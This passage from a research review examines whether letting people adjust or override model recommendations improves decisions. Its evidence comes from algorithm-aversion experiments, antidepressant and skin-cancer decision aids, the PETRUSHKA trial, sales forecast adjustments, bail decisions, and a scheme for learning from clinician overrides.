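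That search also found a gain of 2.5 points from affirming on dilemmas. The researchers call this an upper bound, yet their main analysis found a gain of 4.5 points. This may be because the search fixed λ at 0.01, while the main analysis tuned it and selected 0.001. If both models used that smaller λ, the model without edits had almost no protection against overfitting, while the model with edits was still constrained by the prior. Part of the 4.5-point gain could then come from a weaker baseline rather than from what people said. The live results, which show a gain of 1.8 points from affirming on dilemmas, are a safer guide to what editing achieved.

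A simulation suggests roughly how much accuracy is lost when real people do the editing. Simulated participants reported their true level nine times out of ten, and their choices of level raised accuracy on dilemmas by 5.7 points. With the same live settings, real people's edits raised it by 1.1 points. For a new topic, Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend setting μ with a pilot of about 50 people, so a panel of ten specialists would be too small.

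### Being willing to use a model

Getting people to like a model may still be valuable if they would otherwise ignore it and rely on their own less accurate judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied whether people become more willing to use an algorithm when they can modify it slightly. Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student, and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

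In the first study, with 288 people in a laboratory, 32 percent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share was 76 percent when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. In the second, with 816 people online, 47 percent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share was 71 percent when they could move forecasts by up to 10 or 5 percentiles and 68 percent when the limit was 2, so the smallest limit had almost as much effect as the largest.

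People who could adjust the model's forecasts were also more accurate on average, but mainly because more of them used the model. The third study, with 818 people, separated the effect of adjusting the forecasts from the effect of using the model by assigning people to a method for their first ten forecasts. Those who had to accept the model's forecasts were more accurate than those who could change them freely, and about as accurate as those who could move them by up to 10 percentiles. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that participants often made the forecasts worse.

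For the next ten forecasts, people chose their own method. The average error was 18.2 percentiles for those who used the model alone, 17.9 for those who made limited adjustments, 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. Combining these errors with the shares from the second study gives a rough estimate of what willingness is worth:

| What people may do with the model | Share using it | Average error across everyone |
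|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 21.5 |
| Adjust by up to 10 percentiles | 70% | 19.9 |
| Adjust freely | 70% (assumed) | 21.5 |

Letting people make unlimited changes would cancel the entire benefit of more people using the model. This estimate is rough, because people chose their own methods and the figures come from different studies, but it shows why limiting changes can be worthwhile.

Later experiments give clearer evidence that being able to adjust a model makes people more willing to use it than that it improves accuracy. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), a replication with 180 people, 73.9 percent chose the model when they could adjust it, compared with 51.1 percent when they could not. Explaining how the model worked made no significant difference (63.9 percent versus 60.2 percent). Showing a preference model's weights may therefore do little to make people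 more willing to use it unless they can also adjust it.

In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people could take advice from an algorithm or from another participant. Letting them adjust the advice raised the preference for the algorithm by 7 percentage points but made their decisions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations.

In all these experiments, people overrode individual predictions, which had right answers, but did not change the formula behind them. A literature review in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) covers work that is closer to correcting a model. It cites evidence that people who can choose a forecasting model and its settings are more satisfied and may adjust its forecasts less afterwards. They are often good at avoiding the worst model, though they do not always pick the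 best one.

Dietvorst and colleagues caution that large adjustments may improve accuracy when a forecaster has important information that the model lacks. If a physician knows about a patient's past reaction to a drug and the model doesn't include it, a strict limit on her changes could do harm. Dietvorst and colleagues also call for studies of professional forecasters.

### A recommendation as a starting point

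Policymakers might correct a recommended policy instead of a profile or a forecast. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested a method for finding the policy a person would prefer for rationing critical care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. The method keeps every set of weights that fits the person's answers, with some allowance for inconsistency. It then recommends the policy whose lowest score across those sets of weights is highest.

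For example, suppose w is the weight on survival and 1 − w is the weight on equal access. Policy A is rated 0.9 on survival and 0.2 on equal access, and policy B is rated 0.6 on both. If w could be anything from 0 to 1, A might score as little as 0.2, while B always scores 0.6, so the method recommends B. If the person's answers show that w is at least 0.7, A scores at least 0.69, so the method recommends A. The method picks each question to raise the guaranteed score as much as possible, whichever answer the person gives.

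The participants were 193 Mechanical Turk workers, about half of whom reported working in healthcare. They compared 25 policies on life-years saved, survival and access to a bed for different age groups, using outcomes the researchers had simulated from British data. Each person answered ten questions picked by the method and ten picked at random, then chose between the two resulting policies. Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 preferred the policy from the method's questions and 61 preferred the one from the random questions. Johnston and colleagues report this difference of 33 people, divided by 155, as a 21 percent advantage.

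This final choice is a stronger test than asking participants to rate a description of themselves, because they compared the policies' consequences directly. Johnston and colleagues point out that it does not show either policy was the participant's favourite among the 25.

The researchers worry that officials might trust a computer's recommendation too readily, and advise treating the recommended policy as a starting point for refinement. Nobody refined a policy in the experiment, so this advice remains untested. Officials who rewrote the policy would leave the inferred weights unchanged. To correct those weights, they would need to see every attribute, but the screen omitted two of the 16 because they were hard to interpret. These two measured how unevenly survival and access were spread across age groups, and the model could still give them weight.

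An official could also correct the method by narrowing its range of possible weights. Suppose her answers show only that w is at least 0.5. Policy A might score as little as 0.55, so the method recommends B. If she is sure that w is at least 0.6, she could enter that limit, and the method would recommend A, with a guaranteed score of at least 0.62. She would not need to name an exact weight. But if her true weight were below 0.6, the limit would exclude it, and the method would still recommend A even though the guaranteed minimum of 0.62 no longer held.

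## Studies with clinicians and patients who set the weights

Most of the people who edited profiles and forecasts in those experiments were members of the public. Clinicians and patients have also set weights, in decision aids for antidepressants, skin cancer and other conditions, and one large trial followed the patients for months afterwards. These studies provide indirect evidence about correcting learned weights, because participants chose, ranked or wrote down the weights themselves rather than correcting a preference model fitted to their choices.

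### Physicians with sliders

Kleinerman and colleagues, whose pilot study supplied the probabilities for Emma's five drugs, compared three ways of presenting the same predictions. Thirteen psychiatrists and nine family doctors each worked through three written cases online. The first display showed only the chance of remission and the risks of three side effects. The second also ranked the drugs, using fixed weights that three senior psychiatrists had agreed on for that patient. The third let the physician adjust the weights with sliders and re-ranked the drugs after each change. The researchers paired cases with displays at random. Physicians read each case and recorded which drug they would prescribe before they saw any display.

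| Display | Usefulness (1 to 5) | Physicians who said they changed their choice | Changes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities alone | 3.27 | 54.5% (12 of 22) | 26.3% (5 of 19) |
| Weights fixed by psychiatrists | 3.41 | 36.4% (8 of 22) | 15.8% (3 of 19) |
| Weights on sliders | 4.18 | 59.1% (13 of 22) | 33.3% (6 of 18) |

The counts in the table follow from the published percentages and the number of cases in which the software captured a first choice, which was only 56 of 66 (84.8 percent).

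Physicians rated the sliders significantly more useful than either alternative. Only three physicians gave a reason in interviews. One participant said that weighing outcomes is "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists should be doing". A family doctor disagreed, preferring the fixed weights because "it felt like magic" and asking what the point of the system was if physicians had to set the weights. Kleinerman and colleagues note that a different panel might have produced fixed weights that physicians found more acceptable.

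The evidence that sliders changed prescriptions is much weaker. The study recorded six changes with sliders, five with the probabilities alone and three with fixed weights. If the display made no difference, a gap of six to three or wider in the sliders' favour would still occur about one time in five. Kleinerman and colleagues suggest that experts dismiss a recommendation when someone else has set the weights. But physicians also keep their original choice when the panel's ranking agrees with it.

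The physicians' reports don't match the records either. They reported 33 changes, but the software recorded 14. The total would be only 24 even if all ten cases without a recorded first choice had ended in a change. Some physicians may have reported a change because the display influenced their thinking, even though they kept the same drug. A study that relies on asking people whether a tool changed their decision could therefore considerably overstate the tool's effect.

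### Why a changed prescription is not a better one

Physicians made their first choice before they saw any probabilities, and all three displays showed the same probabilities, so seeing these alone could have changed their choices. Even if more prescriptions really did change with the sliders, only the excess over the plain display, which was one case, could be due to them.

A few changes would count as improvements under any sensible weights. Jack, another of the fictional patients, is an older man with mild to moderate depression who worries about gaining weight. In his table, escitalopram has an 81 percent chance of remission and sertraline 76 percent, and escitalopram also has a lower risk of each side effect. If the table is right, a physician who switches him from sertraline to escitalopram improves his prospects. Switching him from escitalopram to bupropion lowers his chance of remission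 by 12 percentage points and raises his risk of fatigue by 1 point, but lowers his risks of weight gain and sexual dysfunction by 4 points each. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each of these outcomes matters to Jack. The study counted both kinds of switch simply as a change.

No one can ask Jack which drug he prefers or find out how he would have fared on either. The researchers wrote the probabilities and collected the physicians' answers in the summer of 2022. No patient took a drug because of the study, so it provides no evidence on the outcome standard. It also can't show fidelity, because no patient said which drug they preferred.

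A physician can also move the sliders until the drug she already had in mind comes first, then take the ranking as support. One interviewee said the tool "confirmed the decision I had in mind". That could be a sound check on a good decision or a rationalisation of a poor one, and the slider settings might help to distinguish the two. A physician is probably using the sliders as intended if her weights follow each patient's stated worries, but not if they vary in whatever way keeps her favourite drug on top. Kleinerman and colleagues did not analyse the settings.

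### Penalties written by dermatologists

Diagnosis is easier to evaluate than prescribing, because a laboratory can often establish the right answer. Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) used this advantage to test weights written by experts in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*. They started with an image classifier that gave a probability for each of seven diagnoses. Three dermatologists then wrote a table with a reward or penalty for every combination of true and predicted diagnosis, and the researchers trained a second model to choose the diagnosis with the highest expected reward.

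An invented example shows how this changes a diagnosis. Suppose a correct answer has no penalty, mistaking a harmless mole for melanoma has a penalty of 1, and mistaking melanoma for a mole has a penalty of 5. If the chance of melanoma is 30 percent, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for answering "mole" and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for answering "melanoma". The model should therefore answer "melanoma", although a mole is more likely. With these penalties, it should do so whenever the chance of melanoma exceeds one in six.

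On 1,511 new images, the share of melanomas that the system recognised rose from 61.4 to 79.5 percent, or about 31 more of the 171 melanomas. The study reports that accuracy held up, at 79.2 percent compared with 77.8 before, but this figure is an average over the seven diagnoses, so rare conditions count as much as common ones. The total number of wrong answers rose from 298 to 333. The dermatologists had accepted more mistakes overall in return for fewer missed cancers, so their table would have scored worse on a test that counted every mistake equally.

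Their table also helped other doctors. In an online test, 89 dermatologists diagnosed images first without help and then with probabilities from one of the two systems. They recognised 62.4 percent of melanomas unaided, 69.4 percent with the original system and 83.9 percent with the one trained on the reward table. They chose the best treatment for 57.4, 61.7 and 65.3 percent of lesions respectively. However, each batch of ten images contained two melanomas, whereas only 55 of the 7,375 lesions that Barata and colleagues collected from high-risk patients under monitoring were melanomas. A system that gives melanoma higher probabilities will look better in a test with so many melanomas than it would in a clinic, where most of its extra warnings would be false.

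The decision to penalise some errors more than others seems to have mattered more than the exact numbers in the table. When the researchers modified the table, the results changed little or got worse. This is consistent with the flat maximum, at least for this task.

Setting decision thresholds was sometimes a better way to apply the experts' judgement than retraining the classifier. Ten dermatologists supplied their own reward tables for retraining and also stated thresholds, such as the probability of cancer at which they would remove a lesion. The thresholds changed only the rule applied to the classifier's output. When the options included local treatment, the original system's first-choice diagnosis led to the wrong treatment for 21.8 percent of 307 cancerous or precancerous lesions. Retraining with the reward tables cut this to 13.4 percent, and the thresholds cut it to 5.2 percent.

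The result was reversed for patients with many moles. The reward-trained model would have removed 34 of the 55 melanomas, compared with 14 using the experts' typical thresholds and 27 using the lowest ones. But it would also have monitored 3,045 harmless lesions. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how patients feel about repeated appointments, and the tables contained only doctors' values. Barata and colleagues suggest that patients and physicians should write such tables together.

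### A trial that followed patients

PETRUSHKA is a web-based tool that helps a patient and clinician choose an antidepressant. Its trial gives patients a direct say in the choice and measures their outcomes. According to *Extending the Impact of Mood Disorder Care Through Treatment Optimization and Accessibility*, a journal commentary, the tool's developers used data from 130 randomised trials with over 40,000 participants and the health records of more than 25 million primary care patients in England.

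ConsultantLive's *PETRUSHKA tool improves antidepressant continuation* says that the software first ranks the drugs by predicted efficacy and tolerability, using facts such as symptom severity and earlier treatments. It then adjusts the ranking for the patient's preferences about side effects. The trial's ISRCTN registry entry says that patients rank side effects by how troublesome they would find them. The patient and her doctor then see the three highest-ranked drugs, in order, and choose one. The University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes*, a statement from the tool's developer, says that using it takes three minutes.

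The patient's ranking supplies only part of a weight. It shows that she minds sexual dysfunction more than weight gain, but not how much of her chance of remission she would give up to avoid it. The designers have to decide how many points to subtract from a drug's score for each percentage point of risk of the top-ranked side effect. Suppose drug A has a 46 percent chance of remission and a 25 percent risk of sexual dysfunction, and drug B has a 40 percent chance and a 5 percent risk. If they subtract 0.2 points, A scores 41 and B scores 39. If they subtract 0.5, A scores 33.5 and B scores 37.5. Two patients with the same ranking may differ on this trade-off, but the software would treat them alike unless they gave it more information.

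In *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (2026), Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues randomised 540 adults at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom to the decision-support tool or to usual care. The main outcome was whether patients had stopped the prescribed drug, for any reason, within eight weeks.

| Outcome | PETRUSHKA | Usual care | Adjusted comparison (95% interval) |
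|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped the drug by 8 weeks, any reason | 17% (41 of 241) | 27% (69 of 252) | relative risk 0.62 (0.44 to 0.88) |
| Stopped because of side effects by 8 weeks | 9% (22 of 241) | 16% (39 of 252) | relative risk 0.59 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| Depression score at 24 weeks (0 to 27, lower is better) | 7.1 | 9.2 | difference −1.92 (−3.06 to −0.78) |
| Anxiety score at 24 weeks (0 to 21, lower is better) | 4.6 | 5.8 | difference −1.39 (−2.26 to −0.52) |

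If the whole difference is real, about ten patients have to use the tool for one more patient to stay on the drug for eight weeks. Patients in the tool group also reported fewer symptoms at 24 weeks, which matters because staying on a drug isn't the same as recovering.

Cipriani and colleagues caution that these results are less reliable because the trial was not double-blind and a lot of data were missing. Patients knew whether a tool had helped to choose their drug. Someone who believes that software picked a drug to suit her may put up with early side effects for longer before stopping treatment, and may rate her mood more favourably on symptom questionnaires.

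The depression scores at 24 weeks came from 129 people in each group, fewer than half of those randomised. The comparison would be biased if patients who were doing badly were more likely to drop out of one group than the other. Fewer people were missing at eight weeks, but the analysis still left out 30 from the tool group and 17 from usual care. In the least favourable case for the tool, where all 30 had stopped their drug and none of the 17 had, the share who stopped would be about 26 percent in both groups. That case is extreme, and 20 of those 47 people turned out to be ineligible for the trial. The eight-week result is still considerably more reliable than the 24-week results.

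### What the trial cannot separate

The plain-language results on ISRCTN attribute the improvement to shared decision-making and to taking patients' preferences into account. The trial can't distinguish that explanation from others, because patients in the tool group received individual predictions, a ranking adjusted to their preferences, a shortlist of three drugs and a structured conversation about side effects all at once, while patients in usual care received none of these.

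The difference between 17 and 27 percent is compatible with two explanations. The predictions may account for all of it, in which case a ranking that ignored preferences would have kept just as many patients on their drugs. Or the predictions may have added little, and patients kept taking their drugs because someone had asked what worried them and warned them what to expect.

The reasons for stopping don't show whether the patients' preferences or the predictions produced the difference between the groups. Side effects account for 6 of the 10 percentage points, as we would expect if patients had avoided the side effects they minded most. But the predictions also cover tolerability, so they could have produced the same pattern without any preferences. The other 4 points come from people who stopped for different reasons.

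Clinicians' views may also have influenced the ranking. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, a paper on the tool, describes preferences from both patients and clinicians, mainly about common, non-serious side effects. Tomlinson, Furukawa and colleagues (2019) planned in the original protocol, *Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression*, to let patients and clinicians enter a specific drug that they preferred. If a clinician's preferred drug can move up the list, an improvement in outcomes could reflect the clinician's experience rather than the patient's values.

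### How often researchers measure outcomes

PETRUSHKA is unusual in following patients. *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* (van Til, Peay and colleagues, 2026) covers 50 studies, published up to April 2023, of tools that measure numerically what matters to a patient and use the result to help her decide. Nine of the studies were randomised trials, and only 23 assessed any effect on decisions or their results.

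The most common measure, used in 15 studies, was *decisional conflict*, which is how uncomfortable a person feels with a decision. Reducing it is a reasonable goal, but a patient can feel comfortable with choosing a drug and still stop taking it a month later. The evidence on this measure is also mixed. Seven studies compared decisional conflict between an intervention group and a control group. According to the review's discussion, three of them found a reduction relative to educational material or encouragement to think about one's values, but according to its results section, one of those three found no difference.

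Eleven studies checked whether patients chose, or intended to choose, the treatment that their stated preferences implied. This comes closer to measuring fidelity, but a tool can also raise agreement by persuading patients. In a trial published by Witteman and colleagues in 2020, agreement was higher when the rating exercise also showed people which options suited their ratings. People may have understood their own values better, or they may have gone along with what the screen showed. Telling these apart requires knowing what people chose before they saw the match, and only two of the eleven studies measured intended choices both before and after.

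The evidence is also limited because patients were facing the decision at the time in only ten of the 50 studies. Most tools fixed the list of attributes in advance, and only three let participants add their own.

Clinicians have tested even fewer of these tools. *Practical applications of methods to incorporate patient preferences into medical decision models* (Fusiak, Sarpari and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 applications that use a patient's preferences to recommend treatment. User acceptance was not a focus in 24 of them. Where researchers examined acceptance, they mostly asked patients, whose answers were usually positive. Clinicians tested one tool and did not accept it. The review calls for randomised trials and for studies of why patients' decisions differ from a model's recommendations.

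### The comparison still missing

No study in this section compares a learned preference model with the same model after a clinician or patient has corrected it. To do so, researchers would first infer weights from patients' choices. One group would receive recommendations based on those weights. In the other, the patient and clinician could see and change the weights. Both groups would need the same predictions, shortlist and amount of conversation, so that only the corrections differed. Researchers could then check which version better predicted held-out choices, and in which group more patients stayed on treatment and recovered.

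Such a trial would have to be large. Tomlinson and colleagues planned for 248 patients in each group, which gave them an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in discontinuation from 25 to 15 percent. If corrections accounted for half of PETRUSHKA's benefit, the trial would be comparing rates of roughly 22 and 17 percent. It would need about 980 patients in each group to have the same chance of detecting that difference.

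The records of the PETRUSHKA trial might allow an easier check on how much preferences contributed. The researchers could rerun the software for each patient in the tool group without the side-effect rankings and count how many would have seen a different shortlist. If one patient in twenty would have, preferences could have changed the discontinuation rate by at most 5 percentage points through the choice of drug, and something else would have to explain the rest of the gap.

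## Overridden recommendations: whether they improve decisions and what a model can learn from them

People reject individual recommendations far more often than anyone changes the formula behind them. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode 46 to 96 percent of computerized medication alerts, depending on the study. Records of such overrides can help show whether experts' objections improve decisions, and a system could also use them to update its weights.

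Most field studies examine models that predict sales or risk, not preferences, and use the outcome standard to evaluate overrides. They help identify when an expert knows something the formula lacks, but whether she could add that knowledge to it is a separate question.

### Adjusted sales forecasts

Many companies use software to forecast weekly or monthly sales from past sales. Planners then adjust the forecast up or down when they know of something unusual, such as a promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and their outcomes from four companies. On average, the planners' adjustments improved accuracy in three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy more than small ones, which often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward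 ones.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, an earlier working paper by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), reports that at the three manufacturers, large upward adjustments moved the forecast in the right direction 74 percent of the time and small ones 55 percent. For downward adjustments, the figures were 79 percent for large ones and 63 percent for small ones. At the fourth company, a retailer, only 36 percent of small upward adjustments were in the right direction. The paper treats the size of an adjustment as a sign of how much the planner trusted her information, since someone acting on a vague rumour will probably change the forecast only a little.

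The working paper tested a ban on small adjustments, along with several other rules, on later data that was not used to fit the rules. The table shows the average error as a percentage of actual sales, excluding the most extreme cases.

| Adjustments | Software alone | Planners' figure | Half the adjustment | No small adjustments | Learned weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 32.3 | 42.5 | 38.1 | 45.1 | 32.9 |
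| Manufacturers, downward | 52.6 | 29.8 | 49.3 | 36.0 | 28.6 |
| Retailer, upward | 30.3 | 47.7 | 38.5 | 47.3 | 27.4 |
| Retailer, downward | 35.2 | 23.6 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 18.9 |

Removing the smaller half of the adjustments increased the average error in three rows and barely changed it in the fourth. This rule kept the few large upward adjustments that caused most of the harm, and many of the small downward adjustments it removed were in the right direction. Halving every adjustment reduced the harm from upward adjustments but also lost much of the benefit of downward ones.

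The last column comes from a regression that used earlier forecasts to estimate how much weight to give the software and the planners' information, separately for upward and downward changes. It had the lowest error in three rows and nearly the lowest in the other. This is the blending problem again, but here the expert's weight is based on her track record instead of a guess. For the manufacturers' upward adjustments, the regression did no better than using the software's forecast alone.

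Planners had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Their software did not clearly show past errors. Three of the four systems had a place for notes, but planners could not use the notes to explain their earlier adjustments. At the manufacturers, a third of the adjustments that followed one in the wrong direction were also in the wrong direction.

The retailer's planners also seem to have confused how much would sell with how much to stock. A planner who wants spare stock has a reason to enter a high number, but that number is a poor forecast. Software trained on her entries would treat a stocking decision as a sales forecast.

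The most recent synthesis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), is less favourable to planners than the 2009 article. It applied the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. There was little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias improved them.

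### Knowledge that the model lacks

In a field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020). The overrides increased profitability for products in the growth stage but reduced it for mature and declining ones. Perhaps a growing product has too short a sales history for the tool, while a merchant has heard from customers or suppliers that demand is rising.

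George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an article about the experiment, suggests changing the merchants' job to choosing which products to stock. The algorithm would then use their choices to divide the stock among the shops. This would make the merchants' knowledge an input to the calculation, which is closer to adding an attribute to a preference model than to overriding its recommendation.

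People can also notice when a model's inputs are wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In 2016 the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20, based on a family's administrative records, that predicted whether a child would be placed outside the home or referred again. A technical fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so workers saw wrong scores in some cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these scores with the ones the workers should have seen, across 11,802 referrals.

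Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the rest. They evidently used other information. They had the call itself, could still look up the correct records, and had learned the job before the score existed. New workers who have always had a score might check the records less carefully.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The system flagged the highest-risk cases for investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating. Workers investigated 57 percent of the cases flagged by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all flagged cases. Some investigations of mistakenly flagged cases may have been justified, because a family just below the threshold can still be at risk.

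De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that when a displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, investigators later accepted more than half of the families for services, compared with 15 percent of the other families in that range. This supports the workers' judgement, but only for families they chose to investigate, because nobody knows how many of the families they turned away also needed help.

The fault was in the data, and the model's weights were unaffected. A worker could recognise that a family with a long history in the records should not have a low score. The study is good evidence that experts with access to the raw records can catch bad inputs. They would find it much harder to detect a weight that is 20 percent too high, because no single case would look obviously wrong.

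### Outcomes that nobody observes

In the forecasting studies, researchers could check both the planner's figure and the software's against actual sales, which became known whichever figure the company used. Most overrides don't allow this comparison. If a physician prescribes bupropion instead of the recommended sertraline, she can't see how the patient would have done on sertraline.

This *selection problem* remains in a comparison between patients whose physicians followed the advice and those whose physicians rejected it. Physicians may override most often for patients with complicated histories, who would do worse on any drug. The overrides would then look harmful even if each one had helped.

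Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) faced the same difficulty in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, and a judge decided. Judges overrode 18 percent of the recommendations, including more than half of those to detain. By law, judges there may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. Detention prevents both, so researchers cannot observe whether a detained defendant would have committed misconduct if released.

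Suppose the algorithm would release 100 defendants with low scores, and judges released only 80, of whom 8 committed misconduct. The algorithm's misconduct rate would be 8 percent if none of the other 20 would have committed misconduct, and 28 percent if all of them would have. With best and worst cases of this kind, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 percent.

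Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by comparing judges. Within each shift, the court assigned defendants to judges almost at random, so judges saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. To continue the example, suppose a strict judge releases 80 percent of low-scoring defendants and 10 percent of those commit misconduct. A second judge releases 90 percent and has a misconduct rate of 12 percent, and a third releases 95 percent and has a rate of 13 percent. Extending this line to a judge who releases all low-scoring defendants gives 14 percent, the estimated misconduct rate for this group if the court followed the algorithm.

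They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same overall release rate. This separates what this report calls disagreements about values from disagreements about facts. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does, but thinks the court should release more of them, will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm once it releases equally many. A judge whose misconduct rate differs at that release rate must rank defendants differently, so she is either better or worse at predicting misconduct.

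Across 37,855 cases and 62 judges, overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. These estimates depend on extrapolating correctly, but several ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

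The method would be harder to apply to antidepressants, because patients often choose their doctors and a physician may reasonably accept a lower chance of remission for fewer side effects. Angelova and colleagues note that such comparisons become difficult whenever the decision-maker may have several goals and the algorithm covers only some of them.

### What the better judges did differently

An auditor could not have identified the better judges by counting overrides, because they and the other judges overrode the algorithm about equally often. The two groups also did so at similar risk scores and for defendants who were similar in the data. They had similar years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

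The better and weaker judges seem to differ in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on a defendant's mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted more to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain other defendants with low risk scores, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

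Angelova and colleagues also fitted a model to the judges' decisions, using only facts that the original algorithm had. The better judges outperformed this model, so their departures from it reflected useful knowledge. The weaker judges did worse than the model, just as most of Goldberg's psychologists did worse than models of their own judgments. An organisation with enough outcome data could run this comparison on its own staff. If an expert's decisions are more accurate than a model of her decisions, she probably knows something worth adding to the formula.

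When someone's judgement is sound but inconsistent, showing her what she usually does may be enough to improve her decisions. *Automating the B2B Salesperson*, a field experiment at an aluminium retailer, fitted a model to each salesperson's past pricing and displayed the model's price as the salesperson prepared a quote. Profits on those quotes were 11 percent higher than in the control group, although the model lacked some information the salesperson had. The salespeople could still set a different price if they had a good reason.

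### Why an override is an unreliable vote

People often reject a recommendation for reasons other than disagreement, and accept one for reasons other than agreement. The discussion so far has treated overrides as disagreement.

Work pressure can lead people to override recommendations. IESE, a business school, summarises research on managers at the clothing retailer Zara, who could override the prices that a decision tool recommended. Most did so more often when they had too many recommendations to check, so an override did not necessarily mean that a manager disagreed with the price. After Zara gave managers revenue feedback that was easier to interpret, those who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more.

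A recommendation can also change the consequences of a decision for the person who makes it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail decisions that judges made with and without an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation makes some decisions less risky for the judge. For instance, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the defendant is arrested again.

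Elections also affect whether judges follow recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon after it. Misconduct rates hardly changed. A preference model fitted to decisions from the weeks before the election would give risk more weight than one fitted to decisions from a month later, though the judges' views of the defendants had probably stayed the same.

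### Sorting overrides by their cause

Singh and colleagues propose that a system should work out why a clinician rejected a recommendation before it learns from the rejection. They define five categories, each with its own consequence for the model. The examples in the table are theirs, and several concern SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs for heart failure.

| Category | Example | What the system should change |
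|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has told the clinician that she isn't taking her medicine, which is not in her record | The facts recorded about patients |
| Judgement | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6 | The scores for treatments |
| Workflow | There is no time to counsel the patient today | Nothing |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The description of the clinic's rules |
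| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on this drug and refers her to a specialist | The estimate of the clinician's skill |

Only a judgement override should change the weights of a preference model. A context override suggests that the model is missing an attribute. Classifying overrides this way makes it possible to correct the part of the system that caused each objection.

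To learn from judgement overrides, Singh and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a clinician prefers her own choice a to the recommendation r is

P(a over r) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(R(a) − R(r))), with β = β₀ + β₁κ

R is the value of a treatment, which may depend on the patient's condition and on the organisation, including how it is paid. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the clinician's estimated capability in that area of medicine. A higher κ makes β larger, so the model predicts that her choices will follow the true values more closely. If one treatment is two units better, the model predicts that a clinician with a β of 1 will pick it 88 percent of the time, and one with a β of 0.3 will pick it 65 percent. The system also multiplies each clinician's influence on the fitted values by β.

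This weighting is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call *suppression bias*. Suppose a system recommends starting a drug for heart failure patients. Of 50 clinicians, 15 skilled ones accept the recommendation, and the other 35 refer their patients to a cardiologist because they don't feel confident starting the drug. If all responses count equally, the system learns that referral is better and gradually stops recommending a good drug.

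The values of β₀ and β₁ determine whether the weighting makes the system favor the drug. Suppose κ is 0.2 for the 35 clinicians who chose referral and 0.9 for the 15 who accepted the drug. If β₀ is 0.1 and β₁ is 1, the referrals count for 35 × 0.3 = 10.5 and the acceptances for 15 × 1.0 = 15, so the system favors the drug. If β₀ and β₁ are both 0.5, the referrals count for 21 and the acceptances for 14.25, so the system still wrongly favors referral. In this example, β₁ has to be more than three times β₀ for the system to favor the drug. The designer must choose that ratio without knowing which group is right.

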